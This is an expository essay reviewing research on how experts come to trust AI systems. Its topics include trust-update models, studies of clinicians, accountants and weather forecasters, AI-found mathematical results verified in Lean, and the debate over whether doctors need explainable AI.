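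*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) tested this with 153 lay workers on Mechanical Turk, who looked at 90 photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn boxes around people's faces. Eighteen of the photographs had errors. One group redrew the wrong boxes and believed the system was learning from them. The other only marked each photograph as right or wrong. The group that redrew boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it appeared to improve. The researchers suggest that correcting errors made them easier to remember. In the count model, this would give each failure more weight.

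The experiment also tested the effect of order. Some participants saw the system's accuracy rise from 70 to 90 per cent, while others saw it stay at 80 per cent or fall from 90 to 70. All groups saw the same total number of errors, and the order had no detectable effect on final trust, as the count model predicts. A likely reason is that the early errors were much less concentrated than in the insect experiment. Failure to recognise errors does not explain the result, because lay people can easily see whether a box surrounds a face.

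Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, repeated the face task with 107 lay workers, reusing some of the earlier data. They separated the effect of correcting the system from the effect of believing that it was learning. According to the abstract, corrections lowered trust, but in this experiment neither factor significantly affected trust or estimates of accuracy. Participants who made corrections did have a more negative view of how the system had changed, although its accuracy stayed at 80 per cent.

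In two further experiments, 144 lay workers and 94 computer science students judged a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some could change the list of words that the system gave as reasons for its choice. Changing the list had no significant effect on trust. Participants generally thought the system improved, although its accuracy again stayed at 80 per cent.

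Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that corrections lower people's opinion of a system when there is one right answer, as with faces, but not when the correction is partly a judgement, as with choosing relevant words. They did not compare the two kinds of task in a single experiment, and the text system, unlike the face system, gave reasons for its answers. Outlining an organ probably falls in between, because specialists roughly agree on where it is but may draw its edge differently.

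### How understanding could change the count

Knowing how a system works could change an expert's trust in two ways that the count model can represent. It could set her starting values, and it could let her identify which future cases an error is relevant to.

Suppose she learns that a system performed well on 1,000 patients at hospitals like hers. She could choose starting values of *s* and *f* large enough that a few clashes would barely change her trust, with *s* much higher than *f*. If the patients were very different from hers, she might give the test far less weight and learn mostly from her own cases.

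Suppose a radiologist has used a nodule detector on 40 scans. It was right on all 30 scans where the spot was in open lung tissue, but wrong on six of the ten where the spot was beside a rib. If she starts with s = f = 2 and keeps a single count, her trust is 36/44, or 0.82, wherever the spot is. If she knows that the detector confuses bone with nodules, she can keep a separate count for each location, both starting at s = f = 2. Her trust is then 0.94 in open lung tissue and 0.43 beside the ribs.

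She could also discover this pattern from the errors alone, but she would need more cases. She could sort scans by the patient's age, the scanner, the position of the spot or many other features, and most of the resulting groups would be too small for her to learn much from. If she knows what causes the errors, she knows which feature to sort by. The same knowledge can also mislead her. If she attributes every disagreement with the system to a poor image or an unusual patient, she will never lower her trust in it.

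This account is conjecture. Guo and Yang estimated different starting values for different people but did not test where those values came from. The Danish psychologists who tried PrISM used it for at most an hour, too short a time to show how understanding affects trust over many cases. Ventura and colleagues followed trust over 15 predictions, but their participants were lay people, and a general warning about the system's limitations did little to help them. Researchers could test the account directly by teaching half of a group of radiologists about one known weakness in a system, showing all of them an error caused by it, and comparing how far trust fell in each half for unrelated cases.

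### Building trust at work

Experts at work rarely start with the same level of trust in an AI system, and they don't all want the same evidence. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals. One of them, a senior cardiologist, would not fully trust an AI system until it had proved itself "in our patients and in our hospital".

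An infectious disease specialist explained this caution by saying that bacteria in Jordan resist different antibiotics than bacteria in the United States do, so a system trained on American prescriptions could recommend the wrong drug. An expert who knows where a system's data came from therefore has reason to want a record of how it performs locally.

Less experienced doctors tended to be more enthusiastic about AI. An emergency physician in his second year said an AI that suggested a diagnosis he might have missed would be "like having a silent supervisor". A senior oncology nurse felt unable to evaluate an algorithm but would trust one if the hospital said it was verified and safe. Many participants were describing tools they expected to use in the future, so the interviews show what they thought would earn their trust, not how it changed.

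Accountants who use invoice software can extend their trust in stages. One such system first monitors how an accountant handles each client's invoices, then processes invoices while the accountant checks them, and finally processes them unchecked if the accountant allows it. Nine accountants who had used it for four months to three years wanted to see for themselves that it was reliable, and decided separately for each client how far to trust it. One was still checking its work after three years, while another had allowed full automation after one year. The nine had volunteered for interviews and were probably more interested in technology than most of their colleagues.

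The invoice software also learns from corrections, so it will match an accountant's expectations more often over time. This is partly because it becomes more accurate, since the accountant knows the client. But if the accountant regularly puts an expense in the wrong category, the software will learn to do the same, and the accountant will think it is correct.

In *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied how clinicians at five US hospitals used a sepsis alert system over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of its alerts and confirmed 38 per cent of those. Clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to respond to later ones, and to confirm them when the patient did have sepsis. They may have learned from experience that the alerts were useful, but clinicians who already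 favoured the system may also have responded to it more from the start.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022) reports interviews with clinicians who used the same system. They described building trust in it through experience, validation and the endorsement of other experts, without a deep understanding of machine learning. The interviews support the idea that a system's track record can build trust over time, but people who keep using a system may remember its successes better than those who gave up on it.

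Longer use may also weaken first impressions. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, combines laboratory experiments with interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Early experiences sometimes anchored people's behaviour and led them to rely on the system too much or too little, but only temporarily. As people became more familiar with a system, they tolerated its errors better, and their trust could recover. According to the thesis, this recovery may not always be appropriate. The count model also predicts greater tolerance in someone with a long record, since each new failure changes the total less.

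### Experience and the demand for explanations

If people mainly want explanations for unexpected answers, they should ask for fewer as they learn what to expect. Penn State describes an experiment that supports the first part of this argument. Participants used a dating-site system that promised five top matches. When it delivered five, they trusted it without an explanation of how it worked. When it delivered more, a simple explanation raised their trust, and when it delivered fewer, they needed a more detailed one. The HIV clinician quoted by Wu and colleagues also expected to ask for reasons only when disagreeing with the system.

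Neither study followed people over time, so whether experts ask for fewer explanations as they gain experience remains untested. An experienced radiologist may stop opening the heat map because she already knows when the detector confuses bone with nodules, or because it has agreed with her for months. She would be prepared for the next error of that kind only in the first case. Experience could also lead experts to ask for more explanations if it taught them which outputs to question.

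Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by recording how often the same experts open explanations over several months and periodically asking them to predict where the system will fail. If the experts opened fewer explanations while their predictions improved, a better understanding of the system would be a plausible reason. If their predictions did not improve, they would more likely have become used to the system agreeing with their expectations.

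### Model updates and loss of skill

A long record is useful only if the system stays the same. Guo and Yang's model assumes that it does, but developers retrain systems, change their thresholds and replace them with new versions. Suppose an expert starts with s = f = 2 and sees 90 successes and ten failures, which brings her trust to 0.88. An update then reduces the system's accuracy to 60 per cent. After 20 more cases, 12 right and eight wrong, her trust is still 0.84, because the 100 earlier cases that kept her from overreacting to single errors also outweigh the new evidence.

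She could reduce the weight of the old record when she learns of an update. If she cut both totals to a tenth, her trust after the same 20 cases would be 0.70. The right reduction depends on what the developers changed. A new screen layout would leave the old record valid, but a model trained on different patients might make it almost worthless. An expert who knows only how often the system used to match her answers can't tell how large the reduction should be. People may also assume an update is an improvement before they have evidence. In experiments where errors had eroded participants' trust in an AI, a model update raised that trust above its initial level.

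A system's track record can become outdated even without an update, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat different patients. Experts may notice this if they still form their own answers and see that these differ from the system's more often than before.

That safeguard weakens if using the system makes the experts less skilled. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland who began using AI to find polyps (growths in the bowel). The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence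 interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in total after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so the doctors may have kept the skill but searched less carefully because they were used to the AI pointing out polyps.

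The researchers did not measure trust, but if an expert became less accurate when working without the system, its agreement with her would tell her less about its accuracy. On a task with two possible answers, where she and the system make errors independently, each one-point change in the system's accuracy changes their rate of agreement by 2a − 1 points, where *a* is her own accuracy. If she were 90 per cent accurate and the system became ten points less accurate, it would agree with her eight points less often. If her accuracy had fallen to 70 per cent, it would agree with her only four points less often. If she had also learned to overlook the same things as the system, she might see no drop in agreement.

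Experts could guard against this by regularly judging some cases without AI and checking their answers against later test results, which would show whether their own accuracy was falling. Comparing the system's answers with the same results would provide a current record of its accuracy. These checks would take time, which departments often adopt AI to save, and patients whose cases were judged without AI might miss out on its help. Using old cases with known outcomes would avoid the second problem, although doctors may search those more carefully than a current patient's scan at the end of a long day.

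## How scientists come to trust results they did not expect

Old cases with known outcomes can show whether a system still gets familiar answers right, but scientists often use AI to look for answers that nobody has yet. Accepting only the results they expected would defeat that purpose, but accepting every surprise would lead them to publish many errors. They therefore judge results using both their expectations and their knowledge of how the system works. Where they can, they also verify the results, which they can do without relying on either.

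### How weather forecasters judge new tools

Weather forecasters get feedback sooner than most experts because they can soon see whether the storm they predicted arrives. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service about two experimental AI tools that predict severe storms up to 36 hours ahead. Nine forecasters reviewed a tool that estimates whether a storm will be a supercell (a rotating thunderstorm), part of a line of storms or disorganised. The other seven reviewed a tool that estimates the chance of hail at least 2.54 centimetres across.

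Each forecaster saw a short introduction with sample predictions and rated the tool's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. They then thought aloud while reading six sets of details, and rated the tool again. First ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. Final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher.

Forecasters' expectations influenced their first ratings. Those who gave middling or high ratings said that the predictions matched their understanding of how the atmosphere behaves. One saw nothing in the storm tool's output that would "set off any alarm bells". Another noticed that the tool had predicted a supercell behind a line of storms, where they would not generally expect one. That forecaster wanted to know the tool's inputs so that they could look at each one and find out what had produced the prediction.

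The next table shows how the details affected the forecasters' views.

| Information about the tool | Raised its trustworthiness | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| How well past predictions matched the weather | 14 of 16 | 0 |
| AI technique | 13 of 16 | 0 |
| Training | 11 of 16 | 1 |
| Developers | 11 of 16 | 0 |
| Web page for exploring predictions (storm tool) | 9 of 9 | 0 |
| Inputs (hail tool) | 5 of 7 | 0 |
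| Comparison with the official hail forecast (hail tool) | 4 of 7 | 0 |
| Use with a second weather model (storm tool) | 4 of 9 | 2 |

Some of these details raised trust because they, too, matched what forecasters expected. Forecasters liked the hail tool's inputs partly because they would have used similar ones themselves. The web page let them follow the predicted storms hour by hour and see that the timing and location made sense.

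Other details helped forecasters anticipate failures. Two trusted the storm tool less because its developers had trained it on output from one weather model and then applied it to another. Another forecaster wanted training data from more years, to cover more kinds of season. The hand-labelled training images reassured some forecasters, but others pointed out that experts often disagree about a storm's type.

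A good record was not enough for full trust. One forecaster raised their rating of the hail tool from 2 to 8 but said they would still need their "own personal experience" to trust it further. In a survey before the interviews, most of the 16 forecasters said it was essential to see a new tool's predictions for past weather when learning to use it. If they remember a storm, they can compare the tool's prediction with both what happened and what they would have predicted. However, a remembered storm is a poor test if the developers used it to train the tool. One forecaster explained that experienced forecasters learn over time which model does best in which conditions.

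All the forecasters reviewed tools that their developers considered promising, and nobody saw the details of a poor one. The higher final ratings therefore don't show that such details help forecasters tell good tools from bad.

*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combined these 16 interviews with 13 about tools for predicting coastal fog. Twelve of the 29 forecasters learned only at the end that the tool they had reviewed used AI, and none said that this made them think less of it. Several cared mainly about how well a tool's predictions turned out, while others would want to know more about its training data than they would for an ordinary weather model. One admitted to assuming that machine learning was "newer, better, shinier", but said this was probably the wrong way to think about it.

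Good experiences with AI tools, their own or their colleagues', made forecasters more favourable to AI. None of the 29 interviewed opposed its use, though opponents may have declined the interview or kept quiet. Some worried that AI would miss rare, extreme weather because it had few examples to learn from. A tool's record also includes few such events, so it gives little reassurance about them.

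### Realistic detail in global weather models

A forecaster's sense of what weather looks like can conflict with measures of accuracy. McGovern, in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, summarises a test that Madsen and colleagues ran in spring 2024. Forecasters and researchers rated seven-day predictions from three global AI weather models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet) and from the GFS, the US government's physics-based model. The GFS had the highest average rating, but the difference between it and GraphCast was not statistically significant. The other two models were rated lower. The GFS was rated best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast on four.

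However, these ratings favoured the GFS more often than objective scores did. According to McGovern, this is probably because participants preferred its more realistic detail. Participants also judged every prediction against the GFS's own later analysis of the weather, which may have helped it.

Realistic forecasts can score badly. Suppose a storm will drop 20 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one town looks like a real storm, but half the time it picks the wrong town and is 20 millimetres out in both. Its squared error, added over the two towns, is 800 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, an average of 400. A forecast of 10 millimetres for each town looks like neither possible outcome, but its squared error is always 200. The blurred forecast scores better but isn't necessarily more useful, because someone deciding whether to warn of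 a flood needs to know that 20 millimetres could fall. The participants' preference for detail may therefore have been partly sensible.

### Checks on learned models of physical systems

Physicists and engineers increasingly use models learned from data in place of slow simulations. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) discusses a neural network that predicts how fast a Greenland glacier moves from the thickness of the ice and the friction beneath it. Scientists might use such a model to forecast how much ice the glacier will lose by 2100. They can't wait until then to check the forecast, so they test the model on cases where they already know the answer.

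They might begin with idealised problems that have simple solutions, then adjust the model's inputs to match the glacier's present speed. Next, they could check whether the model reproduces the past decade's movement of the line where the ice begins to float. The tests become more realistic at each stage, but there is less data for them. A model trained only on recent conditions may pass them all and still fail in a warmer climate. (In this field, "verification" has the narrower meaning of checking that software solves its equations correctly.)

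To see what each kind of check can reveal, suppose a model has learned from recordings to predict how a nearly frictionless one-metre pendulum moves.

Physicists can first test a model on a case where the answer is known. For small swings, theory gives the time for one full swing of a pendulum as 2π√(L/g), where *L* is the length and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. For a one-metre pendulum this is about two seconds, so a model that predicts three is wrong. The check compares the output with an expectation, but one based on centuries of measurement instead of one person's experience. Passing it is little evidence that the model is right about large swings, because a pendulum that swings 60 degrees to each side takes about 7 per cent longer than the formula gives.

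A conservation law is also an expectation about the output, but checking it doesn't require anyone to know the answer. Without friction, the pendulum's total energy stays constant, so the pendulum can never rise above the height of its release. Physicists can apply this rule to starting positions that nobody has tried. It catches only some errors, because a model that predicted the pendulum would hang motionless in mid-air would also conserve energy. Passing the check is weaker evidence if the developers trained the model to obey the law, just as a match with dermatologists' outlines was weak evidence for heat maps trained to resemble those outlines.

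Scientists can test a model's output against held-out measurements, which can show that the model is right even if its results surprised them. What they learn depends on which data they hold out. If they set aside a random tenth of the recordings, they learn how well the model predicts swings similar to those in the training data. To learn whether it can predict larger swings, they have to keep all the large ones out of the training data.

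Scientists can examine the mechanism, which none of these checks does, by using a method such as SINDy. It searches a list of candidate terms for a short equation that fits the data. For a pendulum, for example, a physicist can then check whether the equation contains the sine of the angle, as Newton's laws require. Expectations still affect the result, because the scientist chooses the list and the method can't find a term that isn't on it.

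Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that researchers often confuse a short equation with an understood mechanism. In Kepler's third law, for example, the square of a planet's year equals the cube of its distance from the Sun, with both measured relative to Earth's. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so its year is √(5.2³), or about 11.9 Earth years. The law is readable and accurate, but it doesn't explain why planets orbit the Sun, which Newton's theory of gravity later did.

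A scientist can therefore know exactly how a model calculates its answer without knowing why nature behaves as the model predicts. Rowan and Doostan define interpretability as understanding of the physical mechanism, and they doubt that a discovery can be interpretable if scientists lack the prior knowledge to make sense of it. If they are right, scientists will find the most surprising results the hardest to understand, and will have to rely more on measurements to decide whether to trust them.

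### When the expert's answer is wrong

Experts' own answers can also be wrong, even for well-defined problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, using reference answers from the specialists who contributed the problems. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, solved 49 of them for an average of under $3 each. Several AI answers that the researchers first marked wrong turned out to be right, and the errors were in the specialists' solutions.

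As AI systems improve, a disagreement between the system and an expert is more likely to be the expert's mistake. The next table shows this effect when 4 per cent of the reference answers are wrong, the AI makes its errors independently of those, and no two wrong answers match.

| AI's error rate | Disagreements with the reference answers | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
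| 30% | 32.8% | 9% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 66% |

The specialists are equally good in both rows. A grader who blames the AI for every disagreement is usually right about the weaker system but usually wrong about the stronger one.

Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers that are hard to guess. Agreement on such an answer is stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no diagnosis, where two wrong answers always match. If a specialist and an AI independently arrive at the same long number, both are almost certainly right. They could still share an error if both took a faulty formula from the same paper. Some specialists had also used AI to help solve their problems, which makes their answers less independent.

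When a specialist and an AI disagree, physicists can recheck both calculations to find the error. The specialist's expectation is a reason to recheck, but physicists use the calculation to settle the disagreement.

Experts' expectations still help them notice what a system has left out. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tested agents on whole research projects and lists a lack of expert intuition among GPT-6 Astra's failures. In one project, agents ignored the decay of highly excited atoms when analysing sources of error. Expectations help less with a mistake described in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), where strong models sometimes gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question asked for. A physicist might accept such an answer because it looks familiar.

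Chandra and colleagues also point out that physicists have to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation before they have an answer they can check. Success on the 50 problems gives less reason to trust an AI with those earlier steps.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes verify a result they did not expect, even if they know nothing about the system that found it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture.

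The conjecture concerns functions that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A function's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, measures how much the function stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can reverse the first, so two different inputs never give the same output.

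Baez (2026) sets out the counterexample:

F(x, y, z) = ( y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³,  3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y,  2x − x³z − 3x²y )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer algebra program can confirm. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so no function can reverse it.

Anyone can check this by hand. At the second point, *xy* is −3/2, so *xy* + 1 and 3*xy* + 4 are both −1/2. The first number in the output is therefore 9/4 × 1/4 − 13/2 × 1/8, which equals 9/16 − 13/16, or −1/4. The other numbers take about as long to check.

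The mathematician Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but would have been very unlikely to be found by brute force. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with proof-checking software on the day of the announcement. Mathematicians who had believed the conjecture had no reason to keep doubting the counterexample, because the arithmetic did not depend on their beliefs or on how Claude had found the function.

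### A proof of 17 million lines

Most proofs are much harder to check. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of a function called zeta lie on a single line. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and code but no paper. The code was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

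*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. If the kernel accepts a proof and has no relevant bugs, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms. This is true whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and regardless of why they chose each step.

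The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis was correct.
- The code compiled without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- Two independent tools found that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly this statement.
- Several proof checkers accepted the proof.

The first reason for trust was especially strong because the statement existed before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier.

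Using more than one checker guards against bugs in any one of them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people found several bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI became good at looking for them. Different people write the checkers separately in the hope that a bug in one will not be in the others. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one of these checkers, nanoda, checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

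Checkers could still make the same mistake, as a radiologist and an AI can, particularly if Lean's logic were flawed. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, reduces this risk because it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

### What people still have to check

A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. If someone wrote this in Lean using a number type that includes zero, the statement would be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

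That mistake would be noticed, since nobody could prove the statement. The opposite mistake, which makes a statement too easy to prove, is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would qualify, and a short proof would pass every checker without proving anything about Fermat's equation.

Sometimes a paper's Lean code proves less than readers assume. OpenAI recently released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily be misled.

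The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra. People can read some statements in a minute, but this one relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Lean can't test whether the statement is right. According to the post, the best evidence that it is right is that the code proves it. This evidence relies on expectation, because mathematicians already accept the classification, and a slip in the definitions would probably make the statement false and therefore impossible to prove.

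People can also check a proof without fully understanding it. Lean (2026) describes an earlier example in which Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified it in Lean without fully understanding it. Rubinstein used AI to help write a 265-page draft that explains the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in ordinary mathematical terms. As of 22 November, the central step still relied on 13 assumptions that the draft did not prove.

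A mathematician who knows only that the hypothesis is true can use it in other proofs, but she has to understand its proof to adapt the methods to a different problem or to see why the primes behave as they do. The Lean and Mathlib communities were fully confident that the proof was correct, but they said they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas.

### Which fields have independent checks

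A check helps an expert decide whether to rely on a result only if she has the resources to do it and gets the answer before she has to act. Mathematicians can usually wait, although checking large proofs takes powerful computers. The Xena post describes running out of memory while compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. Physicists can repeat a calculation by another method before they publish it. Software developers can run an AI assistant's code before they release it, but their tests cover only the situations they try.

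Forecasters learn whether a tool's storm prediction was right only after they have decided whether to issue a warning, but they can use the outcome to judge how far to trust the tool next time. Scientists forecasting a glacier's size in 2100 will not see the outcome in time to judge their tools this way.

Most diagnoses have no check as good as these. A biopsy can show whether a mole is a melanoma, but a dermatologist can't remove every mole, and she often wants the system's help in deciding which ones to remove. Many findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, and a radiologist who enlarges a spot the AI marked is still looking at the same image. Without an independent test for a particular patient, a doctor has to judge the system by other evidence, such as how well it performed on other patients.

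## Whether experts need to understand a system to trust it

Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether a doctor would be justified in trusting an AI system with her patient if it has performed well on thousands of others but no one can say how it reaches its answers. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question. They found no consensus and no shift in opinion in either direction over time.

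Studies of how experts come to trust a system can't establish whether they need to understand it to trust it with good reason. A radiologist may trust a tool because it has matched her answers for a year, and still have poor grounds for doing so.

### The argument from validation

Blackman and Veerapen identify the philosopher Alex John London as the leading figure on one side. His argument, from 2019, runs roughly as follows:

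1. Doctors are justified in using a treatment if careful tests show that it works, even if nobody knows how it works.
2. An AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow is like such a treatment.
3. Doctors are therefore justified in using the system if careful tests show that it is accurate.

The history of medicine supports the first premise. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they still aren't certain how lithium steadies patients' moods. Some treatments with a convincing rationale have failed. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because they thought this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concludes that test results are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them, and that preferring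 a less accurate system because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk.

The second premise is weaker. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) call the comparison with drugs misguided. They point out that only specialists can operate X-ray machines, because users need to know something about how complex equipment works to control the ways it can fail. An AI system is more like an X-ray machine than a drug, since its answer depends on the images and records that staff enter.

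Cinà and colleagues also see no need to choose between validation and explanation, because a hospital can test a system thoroughly and still want to know how it works. London's warning applies only where making a system easier to understand makes it less accurate, which isn't always the case. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, cite work in which interpretable models performed as well as the best opaque ones.

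*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends opaque systems with a theory of knowledge called computational reliabilism. On this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. She can believe the chemotherapy dose that a reliable system calculates even if she cannot follow the calculation. Four kinds of evidence can show that a system is reliable: comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result is only an artefact of the model, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. Expert judgement adds little if the experts approve of a system only because it gives the answers they expected.

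Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot replace this evidence. The explanation of an opaque system often comes from a second program, such as one that draws heat maps. The doctor can't see how that program works either, so she would need a third program to explain the second, and so on.

Their own theory suggests a solution. If belief in a diagnosis can be justified because a reliable process produced it, so can belief in an explanation. Researchers can test explanation methods, as Chanda and colleagues did by scrambling parts of skin images.

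In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current explanation methods are good enough to support decisions about individual patients. As Cinà and colleagues summarise their view, explanations can help people study a system's general behaviour, but users too often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense.

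Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mostly affects images. A heat map shows which part of an image the system responded to, but not what it responded to in that part. If a system that reads health records picks out a patient's blood glucose and body mass index, a doctor knows what those mean and can judge whether they are relevant. She may still misjudge them, but her judgment rests on more than an unwarranted intuition.

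### What a large trial can establish

A Swedish trial illustrates how much validation can show about an AI system without any explanation of how it works. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). Without AI, each mammogram had the standard two readings. With AI, the system's assessment determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the system also helped them detect suspicious areas.

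The researchers then counted interval cancers, meaning those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The increase in the share of cancers detected was statistically significant, but the difference in interval cancers was not. The true rate of interval cancers with AI could be anywhere from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher than without it. A health service could reasonably adopt the system on this evidence, even though the trial did not require anyone to understand how the system reads a mammogram.

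Choosing what to measure still takes judgement. By these figures, screening detected about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If all 1.4 extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about the same amount, but they fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers, then, would probably have been found later or never have caused symptoms. Early detection may help the first group of women, but it exposes the second to unnecessary treatment.

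The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it supports trusting the two together rather than the system alone. It doesn't show what a radiologist should do when she and the system disagree about a particular case.

A radiologist who notices that a system usually agrees with her is looking only at its outputs, as this trial does, but she compares them with her own readings rather than with known true answers. Interval cancers include any that she and the system both missed, which she would have counted as successful matches.

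### Why average accuracy may not be enough

One argument that experts need to understand a system is that its average accuracy does not show whether it is right in a particular case. Errors can follow a pattern that the average does not reveal, as in Jacovi and colleagues' example of a model that is right half the time. A doctor who knows the pattern can follow the system for some groups of patients and overrule it for others.

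Supporters of validation can reply that researchers should report accuracy for each group. Gommers and colleagues partly did this, and found that the gain in detection held across ages and breast densities, and for invasive cancers, but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

However, researchers can't test every possible group. If they divide 1,000 cases by four age bands, three scanners, four levels of breast density and five hospitals, they get 240 groups averaging about four cases each. Knowledge of how the system works can help them choose which divisions to examine.

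Blackman and Veerapen discuss a critic who rejects the comparison with lithium because a doctor knows what she considered when she prescribed the drug. She might decide against lithium, for example, if the clinical trials included few people of her patient's age or ethnicity. They answer that she can make the same check on an opaque system by comparing her patient with the people in its training data.

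They are right that she doesn't need an explanation of the output to do this. But knowing what data a system learned from is part of understanding it, so their answer doesn't show that she can do this without any understanding of the system.

A second argument against opaque systems is that populations and equipment change. One critic cites a model that detected diabetic eye disease better than eye specialists during its development, but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures reflect the quality of a model and its training data, and that a model can give a sensible-looking explanation for a wrong answer.

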